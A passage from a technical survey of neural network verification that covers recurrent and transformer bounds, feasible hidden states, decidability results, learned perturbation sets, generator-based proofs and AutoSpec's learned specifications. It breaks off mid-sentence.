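Unrolling works as it does for a closed loop, except that each copy of the network passes its hidden state to the next. The result is an ordinary network with five inputs, whose largest output is 15. The translation is exact, but a network with *n* memory units gains (*t* − 1)*n* neurons over *t* steps, so long horizons soon become impractical. The method assumes a fixed number of steps and a correct bound on the input at each step. For a policy, that bound must account for the effects of the policy's earlier actions.

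The second method looks for an invariant, here a bound on the hidden state that may grow with time. For the toy network, *h*ₜ ≤ 3*t* works. It holds at the start, and if *h*ₜ₋₁ ≤ 3(*t* − 1), adding an input of at most 3 gives *h*ₜ ≤ 3*t*. A verifier can check this on a single copy of the network with *t* as an extra input, so the query stays the same size however many steps it covers. On a small speaker-recognition network, the tool built by Jacoby and colleagues finished a 180-step query in 2.5 s, while an unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours.

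This method assumes that a bound of the chosen shape exists and is tight enough. Jacoby and colleagues use straight lines in *t* and search for the slope. They loosen a bound if the verifier refutes it, and tighten it if it holds but is too weak to prove the requirement. With several memory units, each bound relies on the others, so loosening one can break the proof of another. On six networks of about 220 neurons, they proved 1,919 of 2,850 robustness queries and left the rest undecided. They proved fewer over longer horizons, because the lines keep rising while the real values usually level off.

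A third method replaces the network with a finite-state machine. It divides the hidden states into classes and records which action and next class follow from each class and observation. A model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a finite system, can then prove that the machine meets requirements over time. Marzari and Marchesini (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state. Dividing each memory unit's range into ten intervals gives 10,000 classes for four units and 10³² for 32 units. The method also assumes that the machine behaves like the network. Two hidden states in the same class may lead to different actions, and unless the machine allows for both, the proof applies only to the machine, not to the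 network.

### Which hidden states can really occur

In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues ask whether, for a single observation *o*, there is a feasible hidden state *h* for which the policy's action *f*(*h*, *o*) is unsafe. They call a hidden state feasible if a real history can produce it.

A verifier that doesn't exclude infeasible inputs can return spurious counterexamples. For example, suppose a policy stores two successive distance readings, an older one *a* and a newer one *b*. Both lie in [0, 1], and the distance can change by at most 0.1 between readings. The box of all pairs has area 1, but the feasible pairs form a band along its diagonal with area 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Any counterexample in the other 81% of the box is spurious.

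Suppose the policy predicts the next reading as 2*b* − *a* and accelerates if the prediction is above 0.45. It must never accelerate when *b* is at most 0.3. A verifier that searches the whole box finds a violation at *a* = 0, *b* = 0.3, where the prediction is 0.6. But no real run contains this pair, because the distance would have to jump by 0.3 between readings. In every possible pair, *a* is at least *b* − 0.1, so when *b* is at most 0.3 the prediction is at most *b* + 0.1, or 0.4, and the policy meets the requirement.

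With a longer memory, the possible combinations fill even less of the box. Each reading limits the next to an interval at most 0.2 wide, so with five readings the possible combinations fill at most 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of the box.

In this example the engineer can add |*a* − *b*| ≤ 0.1 to the precondition. The numbers in a trained network's hidden state rarely have such a clear meaning, and which values occur depends on both the policy and the environment. A sound proof still has to cover every hidden state that can occur.

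The survey's question also covers only one action. To prove safety over time, the engineer still has to analyze the closed loop to work out which actions are unsafe, as in the lane example.

### Estimating the feasible states

Marzari and Marchesini learn the feasible hidden states from training runs. Their method, RNN-ProVe, records which hidden states occur in each state of the environment and trains a classifier to recognise them. It estimates how common violations are in a given situation by drawing random hidden states, keeping those that the classifier accepts, and counting how many lead to a bad action. Computing the exact figure is #P-hard, as is counting the violating inputs of an ordinary network.

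The RNN-ProVe experiments tested policies that steer through grids with obstacles. The table compares RNN-ProVe with random sampling of all hidden states and with a slower method that computes the violating volume from linear bounds, using the same classifier.

| Grid | Violations among all hidden states | Slower method | RNN-ProVe, with error margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 23.87% | 1.43% in 216 s | 1.42% ± 1.0 |
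| 8 × 8 | 21.24% | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 13.37% ± 1.05 |
| 16 × 16 | 4.94% | no result in 45 minutes | 0.79% ± 2.61 |

On the smallest grid, where feasibility could also be determined exactly, the answer was 1.44%, so sampling every hidden state had overstated the problem by a factor of about 17. Each RNN-ProVe estimate took less than 0.03 s once the classifier was trained.

The percentages are shares of the accepted hidden states. They don't give the chance of a violation during a run, because some hidden states may occur much more often than others. On the largest grid the margin exceeds the estimate, so the true share could be zero.

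The margin also depends on the classifier being as accurate on random hidden states as on its validation data, where its error on the largest grid was 1.64%. If it wrongly accepted 1.64% of the million sampled states, those errors would make up 13% of the 127,015 states it accepted. Because the classifier learns only from histories that occurred in training, it may also reject a hidden state that follows a rare sensor fault.

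### Why attention loosens the bounds

A transformer handles history differently. It receives a whole sequence of items, called tokens, which may be words, image patches or past observations, and uses attention to combine them. An attention head computes a query *q* from one token, and a key *k*ⱼ and a value *v*ⱼ from every token *j*. It then computes

*s*ⱼ = *q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*,  *a*ⱼ = e^(*s*ⱼ)/(e^(*s*₁) + … + e^(*s*ₙ)),  output = *a*₁*v*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

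where *d* is the number of coordinates in the query. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns the scores *s*ⱼ into positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose two tokens have values 10 and 11, and each score can lie anywhere in [−1, 1]. Each weight then lies between 0.12 and 0.88, and the true output lies between 10.12 and 10.88. Interval arithmetic gives 2.5 to 18.5, because it allows both weights to be small or both to be large.

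Linear bounds are tighter, but most verifiers still relax the softmax without considering the values it will multiply. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact worst case over a box of scores. It proves that the worst case always occurs at a corner of the box and that, once the tokens are sorted by value, only about one corner per token needs checking. In the example, the worst case is 10.88, reached by raising the score of the 11 and lowering the score of the 10.

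The scores themselves are harder to bound because they are sums of products in which both factors vary. For *q* and *k* in [−1, 1], two planes lie above the product *qk*:

*A* = *q* − *k* + 1 and *B* = *k* − *q* + 1

At *q* = 1, *k* = −1, the product is −1, which *B* matches exactly, while *A* gives 3. At the opposite corner, *A* is exact and *B* gives 3. An earlier verifier always used *A*. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) instead starts from the smaller of the two, which it expresses with a ReLU. One way to write it is *A* − ReLU(*A* − *B*). Replacing this ReLU with its lower line of slope α gives the bound (1 − α)*A* + α*B*, and the verifier can adjust α as it does for an ordinary ReLU.

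At the centre, both planes give 1 while the product is 0, so no choice of α tightens the bound there. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, each score is the sum of 64 such products divided by 8. If every coordinate could vary by ±1, the bound on the score would be 8 too high at the centre, which would overestimate e^(*s*) by a factor of about 3,000. With ±0.1, the excess is only 0.08, so these bounds can still be useful for small perturbations.

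Even with exact bounds on the softmax, bounds on attention still lose precision because the same token determines both a score and a value. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) gives an example in which moving a token raises its score but lowers its value. Bounding the two separately combines the highest score with the highest value, although no input produces both. Ataei's method bounds them together. On all the attention heads of GPT-2 small, it gave tighter bounds than CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

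### Decidability and complexity

Verifying a closed loop over unlimited time is undecidable, and recurrent networks, which also contain a loop, have a similar limit. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network, whether some input sequence makes it output at least 1/2. In the proof, the network's hidden state stores the probability that a randomly moving machine is in each of its states, and each input symbol updates these probabilities. Researchers already knew that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether some input sequence brings it to an accepting state with probability at least 1/2.

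In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) similarly ask whether any input sequence makes an encoder accept. An encoder here is a transformer that reads a whole sequence and returns one answer. If "accept" means that a violation has occurred, the question is a verification problem.

| Network | Inputs considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Any number of steps | Undecidable |
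| Transformer encoder | Any length | Undecidable |
| Transformer encoder | Length at most *n* | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
| Encoder with a fixed number of bits per number | Any length | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| One attention head | Query and keys vary in boxes | NP-hard, even with two tokens |
| One attention head | Fixed query, keys vary in boxes | Polynomial time |

When length is bounded, the problem's complexity depends on how one measures its size. The problem is NP-complete if a limit of a million tokens counts as a million symbols, and NEXPTIME-complete if it counts as the seven digits of "1,000,000". NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP in which checking a proposed answer may take exponential time.

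The undecidability result for encoders assumes unlimited input length and numbers that can grow with that length. Deployed transformers have a maximum input length and a fixed number of bits, so their verification problems are decidable, though possibly far too hard to solve in practice.

The last two rows come from Ataei, who traces the difficulty to the product of query and key. When the query is fixed, each score depends on one token, so an algorithm can handle the tokens separately despite the softmax. When the query varies too, no polynomial-time method can always bound a head's output to within 1/200 of its range once a score can move by between 1.12 and 2, unless P = NP.

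### The largest transformers in recent experiments

The table lists verification experiments on transformers from 2025 and 2026.

| Experiment | Network | Property | Input and perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-COMP 2025 | Vision transformers with 68,000–76,000 parameters | The image keeps its label | 3,072 pixel values, each changed by up to 1/255 |
| Liu and colleagues | Ten sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT | The sentence keeps its label | One sentence, with the vectors of chosen words moved within a small ball |
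| Ataei | Single heads of GPT-2 small | Bound on the head's output in one direction | Tokens of 768 numbers each, moved within ellipsoids |

TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, is probably the largest network here that anyone tried to verify as a whole. Liu and colleagues ran 140 robustness tasks on each of their ten models and report tighter bounds than the earlier verifier on most of them. Ataei's results cover a larger model, GPT-2, but only one attention head at a time, so they don't bound the model's output.

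A similar feasibility problem arises in the sentence experiments. A classifier represents each word by a vector, and the ball around that vector contains many points that correspond to no word, so a counterexample at such a point may be spurious. The ball may also leave out synonyms whose vectors lie farther away.

Listing the allowed synonyms avoids both problems, but ten words with five candidates each give 9.8 million sentences. Ataei shows how to find the exact worst case for one attention head without trying every sentence. But in later layers each token depends on all the words, so the method doesn't directly apply there.

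None of these experiments covers a transformer acting in a closed loop, which Marzari and colleagues list as an open direction. The models behind current language-model agents are also far larger than the networks tested.

### When agents can be checked separately

If one agent has *S* possible states, *N* agents have *S*ᴺ joint states. One robot on an 8 × 8 grid has 64 positions, two have 4,096 joint positions, and five have about 1.07 billion. If each robot can choose among five actions, the five robots have 3,125 joint actions at every step.

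The survey's method avoids this growth by checking cooperating agents one at a time. Each agent acts only on its own observations and hidden state, and the team violates its specification if at least one agent has a feasible hidden state that leads to a violation. Marzari and colleagues write that the worst agent then determines the system's safety, with no added conservatism. They also consider when such checks are sufficient, which depends on the requirement.

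Suppose no robot may ever choose to drive into a wall. The team meets this requirement exactly when each robot meets it, so separate proofs are enough. These proofs aren't fully independent, though, because the other robots affect what a robot observes and therefore which hidden states can occur. If developers retrain one robot, another may encounter histories that its proof didn't cover. A proof that allows for any behavior by the other robots remains valid after they are retrained, but this conservative approach may raise false alarms.

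Marzari and Marchesini checked another requirement that decomposes: two agents standing in front of a box must both push it. They estimated violation rates of 1.18% on a 10 × 10 grid and 1.73% on a 20 × 20 grid, with error margins larger than the estimates. They define the team's rate as that of its worst agent, but the chance that at least one agent fails can be much higher. If 20 agents each failed independently in 1.7% of cases, at least one would fail in 29% of them.

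The requirement that two robots must not enter the same cell cannot be split into an equivalent pair of requirements, one for each robot. Suppose the robots stand on opposite sides of an empty cell, and each can either enter it or wait. Of the four combinations, only the one in which both enter causes a collision. Separate requirements permit every combination of the actions they allow each robot. If both robots may enter or wait, both can meet their requirements and still collide. To rule this out, one robot must always wait, which also forbids the safe case where it enters alone.

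Designers can add a priority rule, such as requiring robot 2 to wait whenever robot 1 is next to the cell. They can then prove each robot's part of the rule separately, provided that robot 2 can observe robot 1. However, robot 2 sometimes waits unnecessarily.

The alternative is a single query containing both networks, which VNN-LIB 2.0 can express. The verifier then searches for two hidden states that make both robots enter, and these must come from the same run. Suppose a shared signal sets which robot goes first. Robot 1 may store "robot 1 first" in one run, and robot 2 may store "robot 2 first" in another. Each hidden state is feasible, but the two never occur in the same run, so a collision that needs both is spurious.

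## Learning which inputs a proof should cover

Moving a camera sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white wherever the scene has a sharp edge. If a bound on each pixel's change is loose enough to allow this, it allows every possible image, and no useful classifier can give the same answer for all of them. Fog is also hard to describe, because it fades distant objects more than near ones and a photograph doesn't record the distances. Engineers can write formulas for a few changes, such as rotation or a uniform change in brightness, but nobody has one for a worn lens or a street at dusk.

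It is often easier to collect examples of altered inputs than to define the alterations mathematically. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) start from pairs consisting of an image and an altered version of it. They use these pairs to learn a perturbation set, which is the set of altered versions of an input that a proof must cover.

### How a generator defines a perturbation set

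Their method trains a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks:

- The encoder receives the original image *x* and the altered image, and summarises the change in a list of numbers called the latent code. It outputs a mean and a spread for each number instead of an exact value.
- The prior network receives only *x* and predicts the mean μ(*x*) and spread σ(*x*) of the codes that alterations of *x* usually have.
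- The generator *G* receives *x* and a code, and produces an altered image.

The training loss penalises errors in the generator's reconstruction of the altered image from the encoder's code. It also penalises differences between the encoder's distribution of codes and the one the prior network predicts. Without this second penalty, the codes of real alterations could lie anywhere, and there would be no definite region for a proof to cover.

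After training, the encoder is no longer needed. The perturbation set of *x* is

*S*(*x*) = {*G*(*x*, μ(*x*) + *u*σ(*x*)) : ‖*u*‖ ≤ α}

Here *u* is the code's distance from the predicted mean, measured in spreads, and the engineer chooses the radius α. As *u* moves through the ball, the generator might produce the same street in thin fog, dense fog or rain.

Wong and Kolter tried the method on digits that they rotated, resized and moved, on small photographs with 12 kinds of corruption, and on about a thousand scenes photographed under 25 lighting conditions. Training the corruption model on 600,000 altered images took 22 hours on one graphics card. Collecting the pairs may take more work than the training, because somebody has to photograph the same scene in both conditions. But a few alterations per scene can be enough. On the digits, a model that saw only one altered version of each image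 had about the same error as a model that saw a new version every time.

### What the coverage guarantee says

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) summarise the guarantee in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*: with high probability, a real altered image lies within a distance β of some generator output whose code has norm at most α. Both α and β depend on how well training went.

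For one pair of images, let *D* be the average squared error of the generator over codes sampled from the encoder. Then β is at most √(2*D*). A ball around the encoder's mean that contains half of these codes by probability must include at least one code with a squared error of at most 2*D*. Otherwise, half of the codes would have squared errors above 2*D*, and the average would exceed *D*.

The penalty gives α, because it limits how far the encoder's ball can be from the centre of the prior network's prediction:

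α = *Br* + √*K*

Here *r* is the radius of the encoder's ball, √*K* bounds the distance between the two centres, and *B* accounts for any difference in spread.

The theorem holds for each pair on which both parts of the training loss are low. Training lowers the average loss, but the loss on some pairs may still be high, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. If the average of *D* over all pairs is 0.005, up to one pair in ten could have a *D* of 0.05. The loss may be much higher still for fog denser than any in the data.

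In their experiments, Wong and Kolter used the smallest ball that contained the encoder's mean code for every pair in a held-out set, which gave a radius of 28 for the corruption model. The theorem would require a larger radius. The codes in that model have about 500 numbers, so *r* is about 22, and the average penalty on test images makes √*K* about 12, for a total of about 34 even with *B* = 1. The theorem explains why the method should work, but the evidence that the ball of radius 28 covers real corruptions comes from measuring the held-out pairs.

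The radius also determines which conditions the set includes. Half of the corruptions had codes within 3.9 of the centre, but frost, fog and snow lay farther out. Wong and Kolter report that a radius of 5 excludes these three but includes all motion blur and image compression. A proof at that radius would cover more than half of the corruptions.

The theorem allows the set to include images that no real change would produce. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error that is zero except for a tall, narrow spike, so its average can be arbitrarily small while its peak is arbitrarily high. Unrealistic images make a proof harder and may cause false alarms. If the generator produces fog so dense that it hides the object, it is wrong to require the network to keep the same label. The same problem arose when Tramèr and colleagues altered digits until people saw a different one.

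### Proving that the classifier handles the whole set

Wu and colleagues join the generator to the classifier *f* and verify the result as one network:

*f*(*G*(*x*, μ(*x*) + *u*σ(*x*))) must give the correct label for every *u* with ‖*u*‖ ≤ δ

They write δ for the radius they try to verify. The image *x* is fixed, so μ(*x*) and σ(*x*) are constants and only *u* varies. Each code has eight numbers, whereas a digit has 784 pixel values and a small colour photograph has 3,072. The verifier therefore has far fewer input variables, although it has to analyze two networks instead of one.

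Most image generators end in a layer of sigmoid functions, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Branch and bound cannot split a sigmoid into phases as it does a ReLU, so the error from relaxing the sigmoids remains even after the verifier has fixed the phase of every ReLU.

Wu and colleagues reduce this error only where it has caused a proof to fail. Suppose the input *z* of one sigmoid lies between −2 and 2. A common relaxation encloses the curve between two parallel lines of slope 0.105, one through each end. At *z* = 0, these lines allow any output from 0.33 to 0.67, but the true value is 0.5. If the verifier reports a violation that uses 0.33 at that point, the violation is spurious. The method then adds a lower bound with a bend in it:

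- 0.5 + 0.25*z* for *z* up to 0
- 0.5 + 0.19*z* for *z* above 0

Both pieces lie on or below the sigmoid and touch it at *z* = 0, so the new bound is sound and excludes 0.33. The verifier can split at the bend as it would split a ReLU. It then tries the proof again. If it finds a violation in which every sigmoid has its true value, the violation is real. Refining every pixel from the start would create too many cases, so the researchers add at most 30 bounds in the first round and double this limit in each later round.

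The gain from refinement was modest. On sheared (slanted) digits, with the smallest pair of networks, the largest verifiable δ averaged 0.104 with linear bounds alone. Branch and bound raised it to 0.139, and refinement to 0.157, while the average time rose from 8 to 84 s. Across ten pairs of networks, refinement increased the verified radius by about 5% to 13% over branch and bound.

The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images Wu and colleagues could verify within 20 minutes each.

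| Images and shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | Average time, δ = 0.1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 | 3 s, 14 s |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 | 39 s, 178 s |
| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 | 21 s, 136 s |
| Photographs, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 | 3 s, 19 s |
| Photographs, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 | 34 s, 256 s |
| Photographs, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 | 3 s, 11 s |

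These radii are small. The ball is centred on the generator's version of a typical fog for that photograph, not on the clear photograph. If one of the eight numbers set the fog's density and the others had no effect, δ = 0.1 would cover only the middle 8% of densities and δ = 0.5 the middle 38%, so thin fog and dense fog would both lie outside.

The coverage guarantee also needs a larger ball. With eight numbers in the code, a ball that contains half of the probability has a radius of 2.7. The error bound above therefore requires an α of at least 2.7, which is over five times the largest δ in the table. As a result, the set that real images are guaranteed to lie near is different from the set that the classifier is proven to handle.

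The classifiers are also small. The one for photographs has two convolutional layers with three filters each, followed by a layer of 25 neurons. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that popular image classifiers are too large for their method.

Training on the learned set made verification easier. For sheared digits at δ = 0.1, verification succeeded on 62% of images after ordinary training and 87% after training on the generator's worst cases. Two methods that didn't use the generator produced classifiers with 79% and 80% accuracy on generated images, but verification succeeded on 37% of images for the first and 74% for the second. Accuracy on a sample of altered images is thus a poor guide to how much can be proved, although the comparison included only one network per method.

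### Certifying larger classifiers by sampling

Wong and Kolter also used randomised smoothing, which works with classifiers of any size. It adds random noise to the latent code thousands of times, classifies each resulting image and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, no change to the code within a certain radius can overturn it. This guarantee, or certificate, applies to the voting procedure, not to a single run of the classifier, and has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

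With a moderate amount of noise, they certified 66% of test images at a radius of 2.7 and 15% at 3.9. At a radius of 10.2, which covers three quarters of the corruptions, they certified none at any noise level. This is partly due to the number of samples. With 10,000 samples, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 3.2 times the noise level, or 10.2 for the strongest noise they used.

### The distribution-shift benchmark

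The developers of Marabou, the verifier that Wu and colleagues used, proposed the sheared-digit problem as a VNN-COMP benchmark. The joined networks have 342,000 to 855,000 parameters. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists Marabou, CORA and α,β-CROWN among the tools for this benchmark. NeVer2, which accepts only ReLU layers, did not attempt it. By 2025 the benchmark was in the regular track, and Kaulen and colleagues list five of the seven tools as participants. Marabou no longer competed.

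An engineer who wants to verify a generator joined to a classifier can therefore choose among several tools. But the benchmark has covered only one distortion of handwritten digits, so it provides no evidence about fog, lighting or larger photographs.

### When the generator misses the worst case

A classifier's margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score, so a negative margin means a wrong answer. Suppose the margin under fog of strength *s* is 1 − 1.03*s*. Real fog has strengths from 0 to 1, but the generator only produces fog up to 0.95.

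The smallest margin over the generated images is 1 − 1.03 × 0.95, or about 0.02, so the proof succeeds. At *s* = 1, the margin on the real image is −0.03, so the classifier is wrong. The proof is still valid because it covers only generated images, and the generator never produced this one.

The remedy is to add the residual, which is the largest distance from any real altered image to the nearest generated one. Here the residual is 0.05, and adding it extends the covered strengths to 1. The margin there is −0.03, so the proof correctly fails.

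The average residual would not be enough. If all strengths from 0 to 1 are equally common, the generator misses only the top 5%, and the average residual is 0.00125. Adding that average extends the covered strengths only to 0.951, so the margin stays at 0.02 and the proof wrongly succeeds. Wong and Kolter report errors for their perturbation sets as averages over test images, so those errors can't serve as the residual in a proof.

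With real images, adding the residual means checking *G*(*x*, μ(*x*) + *u*σ(*x*)) + *e* for every change *e* of size up to β, so the verifier again has one input for every pixel value. The corruption model's average squared error was 0.005, which is a typical error of 0.07 per pixel if values run from 0 to 1. Even if the researchers rescaled the pixels first, as is common, the error is probably several times the 1/255 change allowed in the VNN-COMP transformer benchmark, which is already difficult for verifiers.

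One can instead require a larger margin. If a change of size β can lower the margin by at most *L*β, proving a margin above *L*β on the generated images is enough. In the fog example, *L* is 1.03, so the margin would have to exceed 0.0515, but the proved margin is only 0.02. For deep networks, the upper bounds on *L* that can be proved are usually much too high.

Either remedy depends on measuring the residual on the right images. If the test photographs contain no fog stronger than 0.95, the measured residual is zero and the proof succeeds again. Wu and colleagues point out that a failed proof provides an image that can show whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. An engineer has no such image after a successful proof and has to look for missing conditions separately. Wu and colleagues recommend that people check the generated images and the counterexamples, and revise the specification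 when it is wrong.

### A generator in place of a camera

Verifying a controller that steers from camera images requires a model of what the camera will show in each state. Lin and colleagues avoided modeling the images for a taxiing aircraft by measuring the errors of its image-processing network on test images. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues instead trained a generator to produce the images.

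A benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe uses their network. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two latent numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The image it produces goes straight into the controller, so the joined network has only four inputs, regardless of how many pixels the image contains, and reachability tools can analyze the closed loop as before.

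The benchmark divides the input space into regions and fits a linear formula to the controller in each. The verifier must prove that the network's output stays within a stated margin of the formula. If it succeeds, a reachability tool can use the formula and margin instead of the network. The steering command then remains a function of the aircraft's position, which prevents the rapid growth described earlier.

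Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) apply this idea to whole image-based systems in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems Using Composition and Unrolling*. They compose the generator, the controller and the environment model into one network that maps the current state to the next, then unroll this network over several steps.

In the taxiing problem, one step has two state inputs and two latent inputs. If the surroundings can change at every step, *T* steps need 2 + 2*T* inputs, or 22 for ten steps. Using the same latent numbers throughout keeps the total at four, but the proof then assumes the light never changes during the run, so it wouldn't cover a cloud passing in front of the sun.

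A generator can also produce an image that shows the wrong state. If it draws a car 30 m ahead when the true distance is 20 m, a proof of safe braking may not hold in practice. Another VNN-COMP benchmark tests for this error. Its generator takes a distance and four latent numbers and produces an image of a car ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The check can detect inconsistencies between the two networks, but both could have the same error, so the engineer still needs photographs taken at known distances.

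In a closed loop, the residual may be easier to measure in the action than in the image. The engineer runs the controller on real photographs and compares each steering command with the range of commands the controller gives on generated images of the same state. The furthest that any real command falls outside its range becomes a disturbance in the reachability analysis. This replaces thousands of pixel errors with one number, but the engineer has to measure it again whenever the controller changes.

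### Learned environment models

Developers can also learn the environment model from recorded states and actions. A benchmark in Kaulen and colleagues uses a small ReLU network that approximates the equations of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. This removes the trigonometric functions, so a verifier for ReLU networks can check the Lyapunov condition. The system has six state dimensions, and the whole problem has only 275 parameters. The proof shows only that the learned model is stable. Applying it to the real quadrotor also requires a bound η on the difference between the next state the model predicts and the real next state.

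In the lane example, a proof for unlimited time works only if the total error is at most 0.1 m per step. If *x*′ = 0.9*x* + *e* is a learned model and the steering error *e* can reach 0.05 m, the proof succeeds only if η is at most 0.05 m.

There are several ways to obtain η:

- If the true equations are known, a verifier can bound the difference between them and the learned model over a whole region. This gives a bound without any probability attached.
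- If the equations are unknown but the error can't change faster than a known rate, one can measure it at grid points. Suppose the largest measured error is 0.03 m and the error changes by at most 1 cm for each centimetre that the state moves. Then η is 0.05 m if every state lies within 2 cm of a grid point. Covering a range of 2 m takes 50 points in one dimension and about 16 billion in six.
- If recorded transitions are independent samples from the conditions of use, one can take the largest error among them. With 299 samples, there is 95% confidence that at most 1% of new transitions exceed it. This number doesn't depend on the dimension of the state.

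The statistical bound needs the least data in high dimensions, but it allows exceptions, and the chance of encountering one grows with the number of steps. It also holds only for the distribution the samples came from. If engineers record transitions while a cautious driver steers and then deploy a more aggressive controller, the vehicle will visit states where the model may be much less accurate. They need new samples from runs with that controller.

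The methods differ in how many numbers the proof has to range over and in what it establishes:

| Method | Numbers that vary | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing over a learned set, Wong and Kolter | About 500 latent, for the corruption model | The majority vote keeps its label on generated images, with up to a 0.1% chance of error per certificate |
| Generator joined to classifier, Wu and colleagues | 8 latent | The label is correct on every generated image in the ball |
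| Camera generator joined to taxiing controller | 2 state, 2 latent | Bounds on the steering for every generated image |
| The same system unrolled for *T* steps | 2 state, 2*T* latent | Bounds on the state at each step, if the environment model is correct |
| Learned quadrotor model | 6 state | The Lyapunov condition holds for the learned model |
| Error bound from 299 samples | Any | At most 1% of similar transitions exceed the bound, with 95% confidence |

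Image size doesn't appear in the table because the generator computes the image from the state and the code. It still affects network size. In the benchmark with the car ahead, the networks all have only five inputs but have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters.

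## Learning which outputs are acceptable

For a learned set of altered photographs, the obvious requirement is that each altered version keeps the label of the original. Many other networks have no such label to check against. For example, a network that picks the quality of a video stream from recent download times and the amount of video waiting to play may have several reasonable choices, and someone still has to work out which choices are unreasonable.

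Researchers have inferred which outputs are acceptable from labelled data, from older algorithms that do the same job, and from the network's neurons. The result is a list of rules, each specifying a region of inputs and the outputs allowed there.

### Growing rules from labelled data

Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AutoSpec*, use a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the first number at most 0.5?". Their method has four steps:

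1. Train the tree on labelled examples. At each point the training algorithm picks the question that best separates the labels.
2. Follow the questions down to each end point, or leaf. Together they describe a box of inputs.
3. Turn each box into a rule. For classification, the required output is the most common label among the examples in the box. For a numerical prediction, it is the range within one standard deviation of their mean.
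4. Discard numerical rules that allow more than 20% of the full output range, because they hardly restrict the network.

Verifiers handle boxes and ranges well, but the choice of one standard deviation is questionable. If the values in a box follow a bell curve, the range leaves out about a third of the examples used to compute it.

Jin and colleagues compare the tree with two methods that ignore the labels when they choose boxes. The grid method cuts each input dimension into ten equal parts. The clustering method draws a box around each group of nearby inputs. One task is to predict a mobile base station's data rate from its last four values. For this task, people also wrote rules by hand, for example that a steady rise should continue.

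To score a set of rules, they use labelled data that played no part in making it. A data point is correct if at least one rule covers it and its label satisfies every rule that does. It is wrong if a rule covers it but the label breaks the rule, and missed if no rule covers it. Then

precision = correct/(correct + wrong), recall = correct/(correct + missed)

and F1 is 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), which is high only if both are.

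| Task (numbers per input) | Source of rules | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy spiral (2) | AutoSpec | 99.3% | 100% | 99.6% |
| | Grid | 94.9% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Data rate (4) | AutoSpec | 71.9% | 99.97% | 83.6% |
| | Grid | 77.6% | 99.5% | 87.2% |
| | Experts | 89.6% | 38.9% | 54.2% |
| Intrusion detection (78) | AutoSpec | 99.96% | 100% | 99.98% |
| | Clustering | 89.0% | 99.0% | 93.7% |
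| Radio beam (4,096) | AutoSpec | 43.2% | 100% | 60.4% |
| | Clustering | 38.1% | 10.7% | 16.7% |

Jin and colleagues report that AutoSpec raises F1 by 68% on average over the next best method. Nearly all of that average gain comes from the radio task, where a receiver must identify which beam a transmitter is using. The gains on the spiral and intrusion tasks are 3% and 7%, and the plain grid does better on the data-rate task. But the grid had not finished after six hours on either of the two largest tasks, and experts could not write rules for either one.

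Jin and colleagues used the rules to check a tiny data-rate network, with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons, and found an input where the last four values rise steadily but the network predicts a sharp fall. They also found the reverse. Most engineers would probably consider both predictions wrong.

### What the scores reward

This version of recall leaves out points the rules get wrong, so a set of rules that covers everything scores 100% however many errors it makes. On the radio task, AutoSpec's rules cover all 45,000 test points and are wrong on 25,550 of them. If 80% of network traffic were harmless, the useless rule "every connection is harmless" would have a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 89%. Jin and colleagues discard rules that allow too many outputs, but their scores don't fall when a rule covers too many different inputs.

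For classification, a further problem is that a network satisfying every rule gives the same answer as the tree on every input, because the leaves cover the whole input space and each requires a single label. On the radio task this tree is right 43% of the time, so a network that passed every proof would be too. It would make more sense to keep only the rules that do well on new data and leave the rest of the input space without a requirement. For example, the experts' data-rate rules cover fewer than half of the test points, but where they apply they are right more often than AutoSpec's.

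Labelled data can also contain mistakes, which the rules then enforce. Suppose the people who labelled the intrusion data marked one type of attack as harmless. The tree learns a rule that these connections are harmless, and a network that correctly detects the attack fails verification.

Jin and colleagues accept that noisy or biased data can produce false rules, and that the rules may not hold where conditions differ from those in the data. They reply that experts also learn from past observations and make mistakes. To reduce the risk, they suggest keeping only rules that are very likely to be correct according to their evaluation. Whether this helps depends on which part of the evaluation is used to filter the rules.

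### What AutoSpec's accuracy certificate proves

Each AutoSpec rule comes with a statistical guarantee based on Hoeffding's inequality. If one averages *N* independent observations that all lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true mean exceeds the average by no more than

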